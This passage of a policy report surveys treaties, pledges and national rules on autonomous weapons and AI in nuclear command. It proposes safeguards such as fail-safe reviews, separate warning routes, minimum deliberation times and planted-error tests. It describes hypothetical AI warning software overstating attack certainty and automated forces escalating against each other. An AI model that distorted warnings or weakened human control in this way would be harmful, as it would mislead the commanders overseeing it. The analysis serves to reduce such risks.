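A weaker state might therefore gain more from mobile launchers, spare command posts and named successors than from automatic retaliation. Its rivals can also make automatic retaliation less attractive by giving its leaders less reason to fear for their lives. According to Lowther and McGiffin, the United States did this once it learned of Perimeter, using its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

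## What have states agreed, and does it cover this risk?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none restricts AI in nuclear command. States agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These commitments do little about false alarms or automated forces that react to each other, and none directly gives commanders more time.

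| Instrument | What it requires | Whom it binds | Mechanism it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Two more years of work on a text about autonomous weapons | The convention's 128 parties, and only to talks | None yet; the draft would help with weak supervision and partly with machine interaction |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Talks on autonomous weapons; human control of nuclear command | Nobody legally | Several, but only as requests |
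| US, British and French nuclear pledges, 2022 | Human involvement in informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | The three governments, politically | False alarms and weak supervision |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The two governments, politically | False alarms, at the last step only |
| US statute, December 2024 | AI should not undermine human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision | The US government, as a statement of policy | False alarms, mostly at the last step |
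| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement, testing and senior review for autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Weak supervision and some machine interaction |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Training, testing and a means of switching systems off | More than 50 states, politically | Weak supervision and some machine interaction |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Communication about AI incidents | The two governments, politically | Possibly machine interaction and false alarms |

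### Two more years in Geneva

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty.

Their expert group previously had to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", in the wording recorded by the United Nations. Under the new mandate, it must write the instrument itself. The text's main verb is "elaborate", according to an Associated Press report carried in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, said some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Anews describes the subject as how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside "other possible measures". In 2028 the group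 will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations, and that campaigners wanted them finished within a year. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

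According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. He also said these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Israel has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough.

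Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. But the United States would not commit to a binding treaty and wanted a much slower process. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on the mandate, pointing out that states could conclude a whole treaty in 15 months.

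Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. The same article lists European and NATO countries, along with China, Iran and Ukraine, as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. The two lists overlap, so the size of the majority depends on whether countries that are only open to a protocol count as supporters.

The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28 per cent. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but the treaty would not bind the military powers that stayed out, which are also the most likely to have automated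 forces facing each other.

### A draft about civilians and soldiers

The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), relies on humanitarian law throughout. For example, it would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and those whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It does not mention escalation, crises or nuclear weapons.

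Delegates changed the text before adopting it on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations transcript, the chair summarised the final version as covering the definition of the weapons, humanitarian law, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention escalation either. ICRC (2026) welcomed much of the August draft but said it still lacked several critical elements.

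Some measures in the December draft could make escalation less likely, even though delegates wrote them to protect civilians. Under the draft, states should limit the area in which an autonomous weapon operates, how long it runs and how many attacks it may make on its own. If two hostile ships could each fire only two missiles without new orders, an accidental exchange between them would stop after four missiles unless a person authorised more. States should also have a way to deactivate weapons in time, and should use training and other steps to counter automation bias.

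Other measures would help less. The draft calls for realistic simulations, but a government still couldn't test its weapons against a rival's secret software. The draft also requires states to investigate incidents that may have broken humanitarian law, but it doesn't require a state that has just shot down another country's aircraft by accident to explain the accident to that country.

A strike can also meet every requirement in the draft and still start a nuclear crisis. In the earlier example of the coastal radar that also warns of nuclear attack, the drone might stay inside its permitted area, harm no civilians and have an operator able to switch it off. Humanitarian law regulates how states fight, but it does not prohibit an otherwise lawful strike merely because the enemy might mistake it for the start of a worse attack.

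The definition also leaves out most decision-support systems. If Maven flags a building as a possible target and an officer approves the strike, the weapon does not count as autonomous, however quickly the officer decides.

Late changes may have weakened the text on supervision. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike. That check would have addressed weak supervision more directly than general language about human judgement, though its value would have depended on what the person could see and how much time they had.

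Turkey's delegate recorded a reservation, saying the text should not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised, including for self-protection, according to another United Nations transcript. Self-protection includes a ship shooting down an incoming missile, but it arguably also includes a drone firing at the radar tracking it. If two forces both allowed their drones to do this, they could start exchanging fire without either breaking the rule as Turkey reads it.

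There is a reasonable case for keeping escalation out of these talks. The convention exists to limit suffering in war, and its parties already struggle to agree on that. Britain told the September meeting that the talks belonged in this forum partly because it grounds them in humanitarian law. A clause about nuclear stability would give the nuclear powers another reason to object. But if the talks leave escalation out, states have to address it elsewhere.

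### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons mentions the danger of miscalculation and of a lower threshold for conflict and escalation, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes. Human Rights Watch argued that talks in the General Assembly could give more attention to international stability than previous discussions had.

| Year | Vote on autonomous weapons | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
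|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked the Geneva group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a stronger resolution with 163 states in favour. According to Anews, the ICRC described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

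A month later in Geneva, only about 100 states pressed for binding rules. The 60 governments that make up the difference may not have changed their minds. An instrument can be a voluntary code, and a government can vote for negotiations without wanting them to end in a treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also only recommendations, so voting for one in New York does not bind a government.

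In a separate vote on 1 December 2025, the Assembly demanded that people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted in favour and 9 against, while 44 abstained. The opponents included six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

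The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution on human control after promising such control themselves, but their votes are not evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. They may have voted no because the resolution covers whole command systems and treats human control as a stopgap until states eliminate nuclear weapons, while their own pledges assume that they will keep their nuclear weapons. They may also have objected to other states telling them how to run their forces.

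A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again voting against it. The resolution arranged for governments to exchange views informally in Geneva.

### Promises about the launch decision

The best-known promise on nuclear command came from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, and it neither defined control nor provided a way to check compliance. It still had some value because China had not previously made such a commitment jointly with the United States.

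The earlier American, British and French pledges are broader. In 2022 the three governments told the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover warning and advice. But a person who only reads out a number from a screen can count as involved in a warning, so how much the pledges require depends on what involvement means in practice.

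India joined them more recently. Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also said India was ready to turn its policy of not using nuclear weapons first into a legal agreement with other states. India has long called for states to take nuclear weapons off high alert, which would reduce time pressure more than a promise that humans will decide.

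Russia and Pakistan have made looser statements, bringing the number of nuclear-armed states that have made some form of this pledge to seven. The other two are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, whose 2022 law instead provides for automatic retaliation.

American law adds a little to the US pledge. In a defence act of December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that orders are genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could not withdraw this policy on his own, as he could a diplomatic statement. But Congress set no penalty or detailed technical standard, and the act contains much less about how software may shape the warning the president receives.

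### Why warning and advice remain uncovered

Suppose a radar reports an attack during a crisis, and a badly trained program displays a 99.9 per cent chance that the attack is real when the true figure is about 50 per cent. A second program ranks three possible responses, with an immediate launch first. The president has six minutes to decide, believes the number and chooses the launch. This would keep Biden and Xi's promise that a person would make the decision, even though faulty software supplied nearly all the reasons for it.

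A pledge about the launch decision would still rule out a machine that launched on its own assessment, such as the fully automatic trigger that Soviet designers reportedly proposed. In the example, it also gives the president a chance to doubt the number, as Petrov doubted his computer's report. That chance is more useful if an officer can show her an empty radar screen.

The pledges are also vague about when a person has to decide. Supporters of Lowther and McGiffin's American "dead hand" could argue that a human had made the decision by approving the responses in advance, perhaps months before the attack. Most people would probably say Biden and Xi did not mean this, but their one-sentence statement does not rule it out.

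Governments have practical reasons to avoid promising more. Computers have processed missile warnings for decades, and people could not follow a rule requiring them to control every step when the data arrive in fractions of a second. Some American officials want AI in warning systems because it might reject false alarms. A rival also could not easily check a promise about software without seeing secret code. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

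States without nuclear weapons have asked for wider coverage. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned that AI in command, communication and early-warning systems could raise nuclear risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*, 2026). *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the conference also warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the only one of these texts to name early warning came from governments that have no nuclear warning systems.

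The older Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been a better place for such a text, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to it. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitments on AI. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

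### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

National rules can be more detailed than international ones because a government does not need a rival's consent to write them. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, whose definitions Just Security tested against its example of a drone swarm. The January 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

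Its technical requirements are more directly relevant to escalation. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it should stop or request instructions from an operator. In a fight between two automated forces, this would restrain the American side, provided the weapon detected that it had exceeded those limits.

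The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems, including supervised close-in defences, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Both exceptions make military sense, but they relax the rules when people are likely to be short of time.

The directive also excludes cyber weapons, which could play a large part in a flash war, and systems that are not weapons, such as Maven. The Pentagon has other policies for both, but neither is subject to this directive's reviews.

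The directive is also easier to change than a statute because it is Pentagon policy. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes within 30 days, so legislators would learn of the update the White House has ordered. To stop it, they would have to pass a law.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 raised the question of whether a company should impose limits that the law does not. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was already in use on classified networks. The company wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses.

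In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He said the company had offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability, and that the two exclusions had not interfered with any military mission so far.

Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters for how a war is fought. A commander might also discover mid-operation that a supplier interpreted the contract differently.

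The sharpest example was missile defence. The Washington Post reported that a senior Pentagon official had asked Amodei whether the armed forces could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. By the Pentagon's account, he said they could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to missile-defence uses. If the Pentagon's version were right, the complaint would be serious, because a 30-minute flight leaves no time to call a supplier. But the two sides could have avoided that problem by listing the permitted uses in advance.

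They did not reach an agreement. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

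OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Its published terms bar the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Public officials therefore decide when human control is required, as the Pentagon wanted, and the protection depends partly on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

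Anthropic's exclusion would have been harder for the Pentagon to change on its own, but it covered only part of the risk. It did not apply to the use of Claude to help choose targets in Iran, because people formally approved the strikes. Neither company's terms for autonomous weapons guarantee that an officer has enough time or independent evidence to reject a bad proposal. A supplier can also control only its own product, and the armed forces can buy a different one.

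### The Political Declaration and the US-China channel

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader than the Geneva draft because it covers military AI in general, including decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states commit to training staff to recognise automation bias, having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state judges its own compliance.

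The first version of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, published in February 2023, asked nuclear-armed states to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States removed that passage from the final version in November. This may have made more governments willing to sign, but it also removed the declaration's clearest reference to nuclear warning and advice.

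The newest arrangement is between the United States and China, the two rivals most often named in flash-war scenarios. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In November, the American delegation in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had also discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, according to Antena 3. Human control of autonomous weapons is a wider subject than the launch decision Biden and Xi had addressed, but discussing it does not commit either government to anything.

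Neither side can tell from an attack whether anybody ordered it. The other instruments mostly ignore this problem, but an incident channel could help. If a Chinese drone fired on an American frigate by mistake, Beijing could say so before Washington chose its reply. The channel would have to cover military accidents, and the official who answered would have to find out quickly what the drone had done. Even then, Washington might not believe the explanation.

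## Which safeguards would lower the risk?

Letting leaders wait before launching would probably reduce nuclear risk the most. They can wait only if their country has weapons that can survive a first strike and war plans that don't depend on launching before the enemy's missiles land. Several cheaper measures would also help, and a government could adopt most of them without a treaty. None of these measures deals well with two automated forces meeting in a war.

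### Fail-safe reviews

In a nuclear fail-safe review, independent experts examine a country's nuclear weapons, warning systems and command procedures for ways a weapon could be launched by accident, by mistake or without authority. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, led the first US review, which ended in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), her committee had to consider two competing requirements. Nobody should be able to use the weapons without permission, but they must work promptly once the president orders their use.

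In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps. Most of the committee's report is still secret. The clearest known result is that the Navy put coded electronic locks on the missiles of American submarines, finishing the installation in 1996 or 1997.

The committee also studied devices that would let the United States destroy its own missiles in flight. They would be the only safeguard that works after a mistaken launch, but an enemy who stole the destruct signal could use it to destroy missiles launched in a genuine retaliation. There is no public sign that the Pentagon adopted the idea.

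Congress ordered a second review, which was finished in 2024 and presented to legislators in a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new review that takes account of AI. It argued that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and can be tested adequately, and that neither may be true of AI. A useful review would trace which warnings and recommendations have passed through an AI model before they reach the president, including models belonging to conventional headquarters.

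A review takes little beyond the experts' time, though fixing the flaws they find may be expensive. Rivals cannot check whether the review was thorough, but removing a flaw from its own system makes a country safer whether or not anyone believes it has done so. NTI has held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. The obvious weakness is secrecy, because few people outside the government will know if it ignores the findings, which is why NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommends that Congress follow up on the results.

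### Separate routes for warning

Two alarms are much stronger evidence of an attack than one only if the same fault couldn't have caused both. A government can make a shared fault less likely by sending satellite and radar data to its commanders along separate routes, with different computers and software written by different teams.

Current plans tend towards combining the data. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, wants software that merges satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts miss. The routes could still be kept separate if officers kept a display of the raw data next to the merged one. This would require duplicate lines, staff and maintenance. Even then, two programs trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistake, and a rival could not tell how independent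 the routes are.

Conventional AI tools raise a similar problem, because their output can reach nuclear commanders without a label. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) warns that the Pentagon's plans to integrate conventional and nuclear command systems could let an error in software for conventional operations affect nuclear ones. He wants "firebreaks", barriers that stop a process until a human approves it. AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to launch systems, and AI would not choose nuclear targets.

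Physically separating warning programs from missile controls has little downside, since a warning program doesn't need to send commands to a missile. But keeping all conventional intelligence out of nuclear headquarters would do more harm than good, because the officers there might miss the one report that explains a strange radar track. It would be better to let the information in and label its source, so that they can see when two apparently separate reports come from the same program.

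A state could also use separate radars to guide anti-ship missiles and to warn of nuclear attack. A second radar is expensive, but satellites can see it, so adding one is easier to verify than a change in software. The state would still have to tell its rival which radar served its nuclear forces, and it might falsely claim that all of them did.

### A minimum time before an irreversible order

A minimum deliberation time would require officers to wait a set period after the leader's first briefing before carrying out a nuclear launch order. The government could waive the wait once a nuclear weapon had exploded on its territory. The rule would directly address false alarms and pressure to hurry.

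In Blair's sequence, the president must decide within seven minutes for the land-based missiles to launch before Russian warheads arrive. A mandatory ten-minute wait would therefore rule out a launch on warning. If software saved four minutes on detection and assessment, the president would have eleven minutes, enough to comply with the rule, which would then guarantee that the saved time went into thinking. Officers needed six to eight minutes to reject the false alarm of November 1979, so a ten-minute wait would have lasted longer than the alarm.

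A missile fired between India and Pakistan might arrive in five minutes, so any useful minimum delay before launching a response would mean waiting for the missile to land. That may still be the right choice, but it would mean giving up launch on warning, which is more than a small change in procedure.

No nuclear-armed state is known to have a rule like this. The nearest precedent is a 1980 rule that made Strategic Air Command wait for better evidence of an attack, rather than for a fixed time. A rival could not verify a time limit, and a president with sole authority might override it. Andreasen mentions limits on that authority as another possible fail-safe step. Requiring a second official to agree would add some deliberation, though not a fixed amount, and could block retaliation if that official were dead.

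### Limits on area, duration and targets

Operational limits, such as caps on search area and time, reduce the number of chances an autonomous weapon has to attack the wrong thing. Suppose one harmless object that matches the target profile turns up every 50 hours in each 1,000 square kilometres of sea. A weapon that searches 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours will meet an average of 0.2 such objects. If a weapon with the same software searches 5,000 square kilometres for 50 hours, it will meet an average of five, which gives it 25 times as many chances to make a mistake.

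Limits on targets and on the number of attacks can also reduce the risk that two automated forces will keep hitting each other. A government might let its weapons shoot at incoming missiles without human approval but require a human order for any attack on a crewed ship, a command post or a radar. Most armed forces already use autonomous weapons within fairly narrow limits, so this would extend current practice to newer weapons.

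An enemy who works out the limits can stay just outside the permitted area or wait until the weapon's time runs out. The limits are also hard to verify, because the other side can watch where a drone flies but can't see what its software allows it to attack.

The simplest limit would be to keep nuclear weapons off fully autonomous craft. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls such nuclear-armed craft highly risky because current technology has difficulty identifying objects reliably, navigating without satellite signals and resisting cyberattacks. It also advises against using AI for automatic retaliation.

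### Tests with planted errors

An armed force can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by adding false target proposals to their queue, such as a school with an outdated military label. Staff would record how many the reviewers reject and remove the rest before any order reaches a weapon. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray scans of real bags.

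The test needs enough planted errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. If he catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. Planting 20 errors among 1,000 real proposals adds only 2 per cent to the workload, and five such batches would supply the 100 errors needed for the narrower range.

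If the software's own error rate is 2 per cent, those 20 extra mistakes roughly double the number a reviewer sees. This might keep him more alert than he would be without the tests, so his score may overstate how well he would do once they stop. That is a reason to run them permanently. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A commander who wanted a good score could plant obvious mistakes, or test people in the morning instead of at the end of a long shift.

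Planting errors in a live nuclear warning system would be reckless, as the alarm of November 1979 showed. Officers can train on a separate copy instead, though the training is less realistic. Shanahan points out that no simulation fully reproduces nuclear command in a real crisis, and calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient".

A foreign government would have little reason to believe published scores, but domestic auditors could check them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes independent audits of how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations. Catch rates would give those auditors a specific measure to check.

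### Hotlines

A hotline lets one government explain an event before the other reacts to it. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to say that American aircraft were heading for a damaged US ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their purpose. A government could send the same kind of message after a drone malfunction or a false alarm.

Hotlines are cheap, and the two sides can test them every day, but a test can't show whether anyone will answer in a crisis or tell the truth. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A call also takes minutes, so it is more useful for preventing the next round of fighting than for stopping machines already exchanging fire.

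A war might also cut the communication line. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published Murphy's *Two Black Boxes*, aims to build a more resilient global system for crisis messages through its CATALINK project.

### Learning from the Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* describes how naval staffs then settled the text of an agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The 1972 agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep a safe distance when watching the other side. The two navies also meet every year to go over what went wrong.

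Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, writes that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. Better relations between the two governments may explain part of that fall. The agreement faced a harder test in 1983, when the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage of the Korean airliner. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The American fleet commander summed up the message as "Cut it out" and recalled that the Soviets stopped.

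Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only slightly. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of Winkler's later book, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The agreement has been better at keeping officers in contact than at stopping deliberate provocation. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the destroyer USS Donald Cook. The US and Russian navies still held their annual meeting in Moscow that June, according to the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*.

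Horowitz's proposed autonomous-incidents agreement would have governments share information about AI-enabled systems in the field and notify each other of accidents. He expects it to work best in peacetime. But he cautions that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that disclosure might reveal a weapon's abilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable.

The 1972 rules avoided the first difficulty because they regulated behaviour. A captain can see and film a ship cutting across her formation without knowing who or what is steering it. A new agreement could also regulate behaviour by setting minimum distances between uncrewed craft and crewed ships, whatever software the craft carries. The parties would then need information about a craft's autonomy only after an accident, when its owner has a motive to explain.

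The United States and China set up a mechanism for military consultation in 1998. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against a fuller agreement like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, on the grounds that existing rules against collisions are sufficient and that China has broken earlier promises. The argument about broken promises is a reason to expect little from a signature alone. The argument that existing rules are sufficient is weaker for uncrewed craft, because those rules fit them badly.

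### Marking and announcing autonomous operations

States could announce where and when they will operate autonomous weapons, much as they warn ships and aircraft about missile tests. An uncrewed vessel could also identify itself with a distinctive light or radio signal. A frigate captain who knew that drones would be active in an area until six o'clock could avoid it, and would find odd movements there less alarming.

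Announcements carry little risk in peacetime, but in wartime they would reveal to the enemy where to look. They could also be abused, because if governments forgive machines more readily than people, an attacker will want to label a deliberate attack as an autonomous one. A notice also helps only if it reaches the radar crews, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not.

### Ending reliance on launch on warning

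Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. A government can remove the option from its war plans, or it can de-alert its missiles by storing the warheads or vital parts separately. Either step would make a false alarm much less dangerous.

Governments have adopted safeguards without a treaty before. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 land-based missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev soon announced similar steps. The American missiles were already due for retirement, so taking them off alert was a smaller concession than it might seem.

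A change of plan, such as abandoning launch on warning, is almost impossible to verify, since the silos would look the same. Inspectors could check that warheads were in storage, but storing them creates a new danger in a crisis. Suppose both sides need a day to refit their warheads and one side secretly starts 12 hours early. It would finish first and have a loaded force facing an unloaded one for 12 hours. Abandoning launch on warning could also make vulnerable forces a more tempting target.

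### Forces that can wait

Both problems shrink if a country has enough weapons an attacker cannot find, because the country then has little reason to launch on warning or rush to refit its warheads. These survivable forces also reduce the temptation to strike first, which most of the other measures hardly affect.

Missile submarines are expensive and slow to build. In 2015 Britain set aside £31 billion for four new ones, with another £10 billion in reserve. Mobile launchers cost less but can look threatening when they leave their bases in a crisis. Rivals can count submarines in port, so the size of the force is fairly easy to verify even though its position at sea must stay secret.

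Kimball argues that more nuclear weapons would make nobody safer, and proposes a freeze on strategic launchers at current numbers, which satellites and other national means could verify fairly easily. A state could still make its weapons more survivable under the freeze by moving missiles from silos to submarines without adding any. Survivable weapons allow a state to wait before responding to an attack, but don't ensure that it will. The United States has them and still keeps the option to launch under attack.

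### The main objections

Military officers may object that delay can lose a battle, and they are sometimes right. If a commander waits ten minutes for approval and a missile truck escapes, its next missile may kill people he could have saved.

Only some actions should be delayed. A close-in gun should not wait when a missile is seconds away, but an attack on a nuclear warning radar is rarely so urgent that it can't wait ten minutes while someone finds out what else the radar does. Governments would have to list the actions to be delayed before a war, and accept that they will lose some targets as a result.

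Sceptics also object that restraint in software is hard to verify. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that states may have no means of checking human control over one another's nuclear weapons. Even if inspectors read the code, an engineer could replace it the next day. This is a serious objection to a treaty that depends on software limits, but it has much less force against reviews, separate warning routes and planted-error tests, because these protect the country that adopts them. Rivals therefore have a reason to prefer rules about things they can observe, such as distances at sea and numbers of launchers.

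The third objection is that an enemy might attack the pause mechanism. Suppose an attacker expects retaliation to cause it 100 units of damage. If it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of hacking the other side's pause system and freezing its missiles, the expected damage falls to 70, which makes a first strike more attractive.

A pause that officers impose by following a procedure gives hackers less to attack than a networked switch does. The pause should also expire automatically, so that sabotage could delay retaliation but not prevent it. Autonomous weapons need a default for when they lose contact. Attacking weapons should stop, while a ship's gun should keep shooting down missiles. An enemy could then halt an attack by jamming communications, which is a real drawback. The United States accepted a comparable risk when it put coded locks on its submarines, since a lock that prevents an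 unauthorised launch might also obstruct an authorised one.

### What remains poorly covered

The largest gap in the safeguards concerns machines that react to each other in wartime. Limits on what these machines may attack would help most, but rivals cannot verify such limits. The agreements that states could verify are likely to work best before fighting starts. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) likewise found that the main diplomatic efforts failed to address the new ways autonomous weapons and decision-support systems could lead to nuclear escalation.

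Another gap in the safeguards is bad advice about an adversary's intentions. Staff can plant a mislabelled school among the targets as a test because they know the right answer, but they can't set a similar test on whether a rival is about to attack, where they don't know the answer. The ratings in the table are based on judgement, not measurement, and a dash means little or no direct effect.

| Measure | Pressure to hurry | Temptation to strike first | False alarms | Unchecked machine output | Machines reacting to each other | Can a rival verify it? |
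|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | – | – | Some | Some | – | No |
| Separate warning routes | – | – | Strong | Some | – | No |
| Minimum deliberation time | Strong, if leaders can wait | – | Strong | Some | – | No |
| Limits on area, duration and targets | – | – | – | Some | Strong | Hardly |
| Planted-error tests | – | – | Some | Strong for targets, weak for intent | – | No |
| Conventional AI apart from nuclear warning | – | Some | Some | Some | Some | Buildings yes, software no |
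| Hotlines | Some | Some | Some | – | Some, between rounds | The line yes, the message no |
| Autonomous-incidents agreement | – | – | – | – | Some, mainly in peacetime | Behaviour yes, autonomy no |
| Announcing autonomous operations | – | – | Some | – | Some, mainly in peacetime | Partly |
| Ending launch on warning | Strong | Depends on survivable forces | Strong | Some | – | Only physical steps |
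| Survivable forces | Strong | Strong | Some | – | – | Numbers yes, positions no |
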